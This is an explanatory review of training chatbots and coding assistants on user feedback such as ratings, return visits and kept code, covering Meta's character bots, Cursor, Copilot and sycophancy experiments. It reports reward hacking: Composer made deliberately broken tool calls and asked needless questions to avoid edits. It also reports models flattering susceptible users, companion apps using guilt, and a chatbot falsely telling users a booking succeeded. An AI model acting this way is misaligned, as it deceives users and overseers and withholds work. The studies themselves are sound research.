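| User replies with 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully, with 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot replies for whether the user would answer, which is nearly the same as Meta's later "continuing" signal, produced the most controversial output and did not improve quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected replies provoked users into answering. The percentages are consistent with about 200 replies per method, so part of the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% may be chance.

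The previous section suggested that predicted continuation offsets the bias toward farewells. It probably also favors clarifying questions, which invite an answer but which the thumbs-up signal undervalues. Nie and colleagues don't say how they weighted the signals or whether they chose them for these reasons. They also don't report an A/B test comparing selection with and without user signals, so it is unclear whether the signals helped.

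But continuation can also reward manipulation, because Meta's definition counts a user who stays to argue as continuing the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, not including Meta's, and 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment.

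Side effects can also come from the conversations used in training. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not raise a response's score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans the conversations before training and compares accepted responses with rejected ones for differences in length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases. This comparison could also reveal an excess of farewells, but only if farewells are counted.

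### The failure of version 12

Meta also used the preference model to calculate how often a new version's response scored higher than the previous version's. It calculated this win rate separately for internal and user traffic. According to a chart in the paper, the two rates come from separate reward models, each trained on one kind of traffic, but other passages suggest that Meta applied a single model to both. Both rates are based on annotators' preferences, not on user signals.

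The table shows win rates for the eight versions released after launch, along with the changes in engagement from the A/B tests. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
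| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% (n.s.) | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% (n.s.) | +5.0% |

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic. Breadth barely changed and active users sent 2.9% fewer messages, although a win rate of 70.7% had suggested a large improvement. The margin of error was 2.7 points, so the true fall in messages may have been very small.

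Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. They say training pushed the chatbot toward kinds of responses that the reward model scored unreliably. Such errors raise the score being optimized, but not necessarily a score based on different data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the same principle in laboratory work, where researchers measure over-optimization by the gap between the score used in training and the score from a reward model not used in training.

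Averaging the two win rates would have hidden the problem, because the average is 57% for version 12 and 58% for version 13, which increased depth by 19.4%. The separate win rates differ by 27 points for version 12 and by no more than 11 for any other version. A second signal can therefore be useful for comparison with the first, without being added to it.

Other checks did not reveal the problem. Meta's pairwise preference model, which reads both responses together instead of scoring each alone, also gave version 12 a high win rate on user traffic, at 66.8%. Predicted thumbs-up and continuation apparently did not reveal it either, since Nie and colleagues report that those scores rose from version 7 to version 12. In a small study, both signals had correlated strongly with the preference model. That may have made them look reliable, but it also made them less useful as a check on it.

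### Watching the gap and limiting the win rate

After version 12, Meta began to treat a wide gap between the internal and user win rates as a sign of overfitting. It also capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

Meta's results support monitoring the gap more than they support the limit. Versions 10, 11 and 14 each had a win rate above 65% on one kind of traffic and still increased both breadth and depth. Version 14, which came after Meta set the limit, had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. Nie and colleagues nevertheless write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and elsewhere that using user signals only for selection kept win rates below 70%.

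Only one failure supports using the gap. With eight versions, an irrelevant measure would have a one-in-eight chance of being most extreme for the worst version, and Meta adopted the rule after seeing which version had failed. The mechanism is plausible, but the gap can't reveal a bias that annotators on both kinds of traffic share, such as a liking for flattery.

A limit on the win rate restricts each update but not the total effect of several updates. In the standard model of preferences, a win rate of 60% corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.41. Eight successive updates of this size, scored by the same reward model, add up to 3.2, so the last version would beat the original 96% of the time.

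Meta retrained its reward models between updates. A reward model trained on data up to mid-October 2024 agreed with annotators on only 51% of comparisons from their live chats in the November batch, barely better than chance. Adding the November data to its training raised agreement to 63%. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round.

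### What seven-day engagement tests can miss

Six of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth, but not all of the gains came from training. In version 9, adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain.

The larger problem, which OpenAI also had with GPT-4o, is that the tests measured what the training was meant to increase. A version that kept people chatting through guilt or flattery would have passed. Version 12 counted as a failure because active users sent fewer messages, but a version that gave people what they wanted sooner could also have led them to send fewer.

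Nie and colleagues also tracked refusals of harmless requests and responses that broke a character's instructions, and both became less common. Neither measure would detect flattery or dependence. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. The researchers treat this as an improvement, but it could also reflect more flattery. They report no measure of users' well-being.

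Seven days may also be too short. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted Llama 3.1 70B, the same model Meta trained for its characters, to seek a personal relationship with the user to varying degrees, or to avoid one. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these variants for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

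In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. If it shrank steadily, it was still above 9 points after the first week's five sessions, so a one-week test would have overstated the lasting appeal. Participants' sadness at ending conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking variants. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Participants had agreed to chat every weekday, so the trial didn't measure how often they would have returned by choice.

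*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, with two surveys of Character.AI users about 12 months apart. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study was also observational, so companionship may have lowered well-being, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. Meta could separate these explanations for its own characters by keeping a random group of users on an early version for several months and surveying them and other users, as Facebook did with its MSI ranking.

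## Coding assistants: accepted suggestions and code that is kept

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models several times a day by rewarding them directly for user reactions, an approach Meta decided against for its character chatbots. One of Cursor's models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

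### When to suggest nothing

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach the model to show nothing in such cases. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

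0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code and suggest more there.

The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects the data for the next step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

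### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

These two figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The table repeats the calculation for three 2025 updates to a similar feature of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. GitHub A/B tested each update against the previous version. The last column assumes that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

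| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Developers benefit from fewer interruptions. GitHub made the May update because developers had complained of too many suggestions, and developers hid suggestions 20% less often afterward. But the acceptance rate rose most in November, when the number of accepted suggestions probably fell.

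Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about the autocomplete in the Windsurf code editor, notes that a model could achieve an excellent acceptance rate by suggesting something obvious once an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of predictions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code the model helps people write.

Acceptance rate also doesn't account for the length of a suggestion. GitHub originally optimized Copilot to maximize acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* says this could favor many short, simple suggestions. For example, a closing bracket is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke.

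### Counting the characters that stay

GitHub now also counts accepted and retained characters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) defines these as characters that a user accepts and has not reverted 30 seconds or five minutes later. The invented example below compares a 20-character completion with a 200-character one. The last two columns are averages per suggestion shown.

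| Completion | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted | Characters retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, all kept | 60% | 12 | 12 |
| Long, 40% deleted | 35% | 70 | 42 |
| Long, 90% deleted | 35% | 70 | 7 |

The long completion always has a lower acceptance rate than the short one but more characters accepted. It has more characters retained only if programmers keep more than about 17% of it.

Counting retained characters still leaves out the time people spend reading and deleting bad code. Subtracting half a point for each deleted character would give the long completion 28 points if users delete 40% of it and −24.5 if they delete 90%. The measure also rewards length, so a model's score rises if it adds comments that nobody bothers to delete.

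GitHub saw a similar side effect when it used reinforcement learning to reward completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early version wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

The finished model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The first measure favors long suggestions and the second favors short, safe ones, so a rise in both is better evidence of improvement than a rise in either alone. But the new model also responded 35% faster, which may explain part of the gain. In a later Copilot experiment by Gong and colleagues, a setting that made the same model's suggestions appear 11% more slowly reduced the number accepted by 8%.

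In another of their tests, a new model produced slightly more accepted suggestions than the existing system (+2.9%, not statistically significant), but the number of characters retained after five minutes fell by 11.6%. The team had suspected that programmers accept a promising start, then delete or rewrite it because the rest is missing. They had already trained the model on longer, more complete examples. This increased the average insertion from 38 to 59 characters but did not reliably prevent the decline. After changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, the decline was 2.4% and no longer significant.

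The editor affects the other signals too. Stopping it from showing ignored suggestions again in another form reduced dismissals by 22%, with no change to the model. A company that trained on dismissals without fixing the display would penalize the model for a problem with the editor.

Gong and colleagues used acceptances and dismissals to calibrate a language model that judged suggestions, rather than using them directly as rewards. The judge's assessments and a set of fixed rules determined the reward. Rules can also be exploited. When the team added a bonus for responses with several edits, the model being trained learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments, and the team removed the bonus.

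Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on individual subscribers' interactions unless they opt out, under a policy announced in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data can include outputs that users accepted or modified, as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Retraining Composer every five hours

Cursor extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs test suites on the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. One suite, built from Cursor engineers' own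 coding sessions, measures correctness and code quality, among other things.

Composer's reward depends partly on the edits it makes, but Cursor has not published a full list of the user behaviors it rewards. It describes two signals it uses to evaluate its agents in A/B tests. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines the first, "Keep Rate", as the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error report counts as a bad one.

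In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the new training increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses were also 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no confidence intervals. If the reward used the same signals, these results are weak evidence of improvement, as A/B test results were for GPT-4o.

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

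In the other hack, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalize it for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it does not say how.

Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and the chance of keeping it is 40%. The edit's expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. Subtracting 0.3 for an unnecessary question would make the edit the better choice. Tab's reward also gives 0 for making no suggestion, but in that case the programmer goes on typing. A Composer user has asked for work, so avoiding it has a downside that the reward left out.

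Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users judge the result, and that each attempt works like a bug report. That holds for problems that users or staff notice. In both cases, users got worse service, but the reward did not reflect it.

### Why code is easier than conversation

Programmers can check a model's work by running the code, while people seeking advice or reassurance often have no comparable check. Whether the code produces an error does not depend on how much the programmer liked the answer. Companies that build coding assistants can run the same check before release. GitHub, for example, inserts Copilot's suggestions into existing projects and measures how often the code builds and passes its tests.

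Deleting accepted code is also a quick, specific sign of regret. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit and can trace it to that edit, whereas it can't trace a return visit to a single edit. The deletion shows that the user's first impression was wrong, while a thumbs-up records only that impression.

Tests work less well for completions because the code is often unfinished. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, says that running the code usually takes too many resources or gives too little information to be the main reward for completion. Running the code can also reward the wrong behavior. Cognition describes a model that responded to a half-typed function by trying to make the file runnable again, when the programmer was still typing.

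A model's test scores also may not predict how much of its code users keep. Across 8 to 10 Copilot experiments in each of two development phases, Gong and colleagues found weak correlations (0.07 to 0.36) between a model's score on a multi-line completion test and the change in retained characters, none of them statistically significant. With so few experiments, the true relationship could be stronger, but a company cannot assume that one measure can replace the other.

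### Defects that nobody notices

Both the Keep Rate and dissatisfied replies depend on the user noticing a problem. In the invented example below, a new model makes as many errors as the old one, but more of them are hidden.

| Per 100 edits | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the user notices and removes | 10 | 4 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 16 |
| Edits kept | 90 | 96 |

The new model looks better on persistence and probably on complaints, although its code is no more correct and the remaining errors are harder to find. A model could produce this result by suppressing error messages instead of fixing their cause. Adding the two signals together would not help, because both favor code whose errors are hidden. Tests the user has not seen, or a record of later bug fixes, could reveal some of these errors.

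Longer observation helps only if someone eventually examines the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed nearly 650,000 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify code attributed to AI agents sooner than human code. But code with similar survival can still differ in defects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but received bug fixes at about 1.5 times the rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied that study's design to their own data, the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

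Code can also survive because nobody has reviewed it. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, observes that people rarely assess the quality of the code agents write, although that quality affects how easily a team can keep developing the software. A user who moves on to the next feature without reading the code gives Cursor the same positive signal as one who has checked it carefully.

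The amount of code kept is also a poor measure of its importance. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* describes a measure of the share of newly committed code that comes from its Windsurf editor, and reports 94% for its own staff. Cognition warns that much of the AI's share is routine code, while the few percent that people write often contain the core logic and take far longer per line. The measure also counts documentation as code and does not count deletions of old code, which are sometimes the most useful changes.

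## Experiments on whether ratings and return visits share a bias toward flattery

When programmers delete code they had accepted, Cursor can record that they changed their minds. Developers of general chatbots rarely get this kind of correction and rely mostly on ratings and return visits. The first section's example assumed that both signals are biased toward flattery, by 2 for thumbs-up ratings and 1 for return visits. Both were higher for the flattering GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B test, but the update changed many things at once, so experiments that vary only how a chatbot treats people give clearer evidence.

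### Flattered people give higher ratings and plan to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Without knowing the verdict, participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or agreed with the forum.

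In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model's instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers, on scales of about seven points. All the differences are statistically significant.

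| Answer | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

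Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants described the two models as "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so asking users whether a chatbot is fair would probably not reveal flattery.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. People may therefore prefer approval to disapproval without preferring it to a balanced answer. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the approval. The imagined disputes avoid that problem because the forum had given a verdict, and sycophantic replies had a larger advantage in them than in the live chats.

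The evidence on return visits is weaker than the evidence on ratings. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the model again but did not observe whether they came back. At Meta, answers to a similar question predicted next-day visits to a video platform, though habit may explain much of that link.

### What the shared bias does to a combined score

Suppose the changes in quality ratings and return intentions are the biases of two signals that measure value equally well and are equally noisy, each with a noise variance of 1. By the first section's formula, the weights that cancel the bias toward flattery would give the combined score a noise variance of about 30 in the first experiment, 480 in the second and 26 in the live chats.

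Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the confidence intervals for the two effects overlap widely in each experiment. The biases could therefore be equal, which would make cancellation impossible. If flattery also makes a response less useful, the true biases are larger than the measured changes, and cancellation adds even more noise.

Flattery lowered users' willingness to repair the relationship, the opposite of its effect on quality ratings. In the live chats, averaging the two measures with equal weight would leave almost no flattery bias, and the average would have a noise variance of about 0.5. But willingness to apologize indicates good advice only when the user was at fault. A chatbot that told everyone to apologize, including people whose partners mistreat them, would score well. Developers would also need an outside judgment of who was at fault in each dispute, and the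 measure doesn't apply to conversations on other subjects.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, which can show whether a chatbot's appeal lasts in a way that a single conversation can't. They varied humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, but not agreement with the user, so the trial provides only indirect evidence about flattery.

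The researchers distinguish liking a chatbot, measured by how engaging and likeable people found it, from wanting more of it. The relationship-seeking variants lost most of their early advantage in engagement, partly because people tired of them and partly because people warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. But wanting was higher after a month, when people who had used the relationship-seeking variants were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

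Liking and wanting therefore diverged over time, but both were still higher for the relationship-seeking variants at the end, so averaging them would not have removed the bias. Both also peaked at the same moderately relationship-seeking setting, which means a developer would have picked the same variant using either measure.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking variants made this pattern more common, by about one additional person for every 23 who used them. The overall rate of 23% is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. For most individuals, liking and wanting changed in the same direction.

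Ratings of helpfulness did not share the bias. People rated the relationship-seeking variants no more helpful than the others, with a difference of 0.2 points, and this did not change over the month. Developers worried about excessive warmth could ask users whether a response was helpful instead of whether it was engaging. This may not work for flattery, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies higher in quality.

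At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This was the trial's behavioral test of attachment, and on average the results did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding variants. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, but this compares two trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

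### Time spent, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT and OpenAI trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were free to use it for longer, and the researchers measured how long they spent on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The findings below come from comparing these groups and from comparing heavy users with light users.

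| Comparison | Random assignment? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice and text | Yes | More use with the voice (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4); slightly less loneliness and dependence for the same amount of use |
| Personal topics and free choice | Yes | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence for the same amount of use |
| Heavy and light users | No | More loneliness and dependence among heavy users, and less contact with other people |

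The randomized effects are small. For the same amount of use, the engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale. This figure excludes any effect of the extra time the voice led people to spend. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that 2,539 people joined the trial, so more than 60% did not complete it. If the conditions led different kinds of people to drop out, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

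Heavy use may partly result from people's difficulties rather than cause them. Phang and colleagues found that people who had less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Giving heavy use a negative weight may not fix the bias of return visits. In this trial, it would have counted against the engaging voice, although people who used that voice were slightly less dependent than text users with the same amount of use.

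### How an average hides flattery aimed at a few users

A chatbot can also flatter some users and not others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal.

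In one version, only 2% of the simulated users gave high ratings to responses that encouraged them. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model learned to encourage these users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The model could also learn this pattern from differences between users other than gullibility.

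Behavior that harms only a few users barely changes the overall average. If the well-being of 2% of users falls by one standard deviation, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. A survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance threshold, but only 16 in each group if all of them were susceptible. If everyone else gained 0.03 standard deviations, the overall average would rise.

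Weights that cancel the flattery bias on average can also leave a bias among susceptible users. Suppose ratings have a flattery bias of 3 among the susceptible 2% of users and none among the rest, for an average of 0.06. A second signal with a bias of −0.06 for everyone would cancel this average in an equal-weight combination, but the combined score would have a bias of 1.47 among susceptible users. A model that can recognize those users can raise its reward by flattering only them.

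Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training examples, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the remaining harmful advice harder to notice. As with the needless farewells on Meta AI, training on one set of conversations did not offset a bad reward in another.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the differences between them were probably easier to spot than those between real people. Later evidence from real conversations fits parts of the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for cases where it might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe risk, that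 of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A company that tracked average approval would therefore see a small improvement if such conversations became more common. People choose whether to rate, so the data have the response bias described earlier for surveys. The study was also observational and did not test whether training on ratings caused the behavior or whether Claude singled out susceptible users. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that a flattering model can pass tests with real users, but it did not show that the model singled out susceptible users either.

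### Ratings given after the consequences

In the first section's example, the survey had a bias of −1 because people who had acted on flattery later rated it lower. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Many regretted it, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". According to The Decoder, approval was below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's moral judgments or scripts.

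In about 50 other cases, people adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them. Most still held those beliefs afterward. Their later ratings would probably still be favorable, so the assumed bias of −1 holds only for mistakes that users eventually recognize.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that collects later ratings of chatbot answers. Users first rate an answer. When the extension detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the answer differently. Over two weeks, participants revised their trust in the answers, mostly downward, and attributed this to checking other sources or revisiting their options.

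This evidence is weak because it comes from eight people and 71 follow-up ratings. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities that participants rated. The study also didn't vary how flattering the answers were, so it can't show whether later ratings penalize flattery in particular. It does show that developers can collect follow-up ratings without waiting months, at least when a decision leaves a trace in the browser.

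*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a response, instead of waiting for the real one. An immediate rating depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and a chatbot can improve that expectation without improving the outcome. The paper argues mathematically that hindsight generally reduces this problem. However, the simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot led the user to expect, and it must be realistic, which is easier to achieve for a purchase with known features than for a quarrel between friends.

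### Judgments by third parties

Outsiders have less reason than the user to welcome flattery. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases. The researchers got similar results with paid online workers as judges, so the finding does not depend only on one forum's norms. This is good evidence that outsiders would penalize much of the approval that chatbots give, although outsiders also hear only one side of the dispute.

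If developers ask outside annotators to guess what a user would like, the annotators may reproduce the user's bias. Participants in the imagined disputes had no personal stake, but the researchers asked them to put themselves in the person's place, and they preferred the flattering replies. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators do have one advantage, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can't adapt its flattery to that person as it can with a user.

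Companies often use language models as the third party because they are cheaper. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often reduced the harmful behavior but did not reliably eliminate it. In one setting, the chatbot's attempt to make a booking failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was more likely to miss.

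A judge trained on human preferences can also share the users' bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and found that it sometimes preferred the response more likely to distort a user's beliefs or decisions.

### Measures of users' lives

Well-being is closer than any rating to what developers want to improve, but it is hard to use as a signal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with relationship-seeking variants changed a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health changed by 0.04, also not statistically significant. These results are strong evidence about a month of short daily conversations in a general population, but they do not rule out harm to a small group or over a longer period.

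If a rating is higher for warmer responses, adding a measure that warmth doesn't affect can only dilute the bias. Developers would have to give the rating no weight to remove it. Well-being scores, like return visits, can't be traced to a single response. Developers could still use them to compare versions of a chatbot if they assign people to versions at random and report results for vulnerable users separately.

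## Rules for combining reward models, and how they performed in experiments

A weighted sum can dilute one reward model's bias, or cancel it if another model has the opposite bias, but it also lets a very high score on one reward offset a bad score on another. Researchers have tested several other rules. In the example below, response A scores 5 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and response B scores 1.5 on both.

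| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | A |
| First reward, if the second is at least 0 | ruled out | 1.5 | B |
| Minimum | −1 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | −2.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −1.32 | −0.40 | B |
| Sum after normalizing each reward | 0 | 0 | tie |

Which response is better depends on what the rewards measure. If both rewards estimate the same quality, with independent errors of similar size, their average is a sensible estimate and A is better. If the first reward measures helpfulness and the second measures safety, A may be a very helpful answer to a request that the model should have refused.

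### The weighted sum

The usual rule is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n

A weighted sum lets a point on one reward make up for a fixed number of points on another, however low the second score is. For example, response A might score 5 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while response B scores 1.5 on both. With weights of w and 1 − w, A's total is 6w − 1 and B's is 1.5, so B ranks first if w is below about 0.42. But a response with scores of 50 and −1 would beat B even at w = 0.05, and reinforcement learning tends to find responses with such extreme scores.

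Meta used fixed weights for hearts, helpfulness and safety, and ShareChat learned its weights from a proxy for retention.

### A threshold for each reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replaced the fixed weights with a constraint:

maximize v₀ subject to v_i ≥ θ_i for every other reward i

Here v_i is the average of reward i over the model's responses, and θ_i is its threshold. Each constrained reward has a weight μ_i, which changes during training:

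new μ_i = old μ_i + η(θ_i − v_i), but never below 0

where η is a small step size. The weight grows while the reward is below its threshold and shrinks once the reward is above it. The rule assumes that developers know the right threshold, which is the level where raising the reward further starts to make responses worse. Moskovitz and colleagues call this level the proxy point.

They tested the idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results by an average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained the model on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

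The best levels for the two rewards together differed from the levels found by training on each alone. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the levels of two rewards, and let quality be

2x + 2y − x² − y² − xy

where the last term is a side effect that the two rewards produce together. With y at 0, quality is highest at x = 1, and the same holds for y. With both rewards in use, the best level for each is 2/3, which gives a quality of 1.33. Setting both to 1 gives only 1. In the experiment, too, thresholds that the researchers had estimated jointly worked better than thresholds estimated separately. If thumbs-up ratings and return visits both encourage flattery, a safe limit for one may be too high when developers train on both.

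The best version of the method held each reward at its threshold instead of only requiring the reward to reach it. A reward's weight can become negative in this version, so training lowers the reward if it overshoots. The main objective was to stay close to the original model. This version outperformed the fixed weighted sum, even with the best of the ten settings the researchers tried for the sum. It also remained more stable when they trained three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

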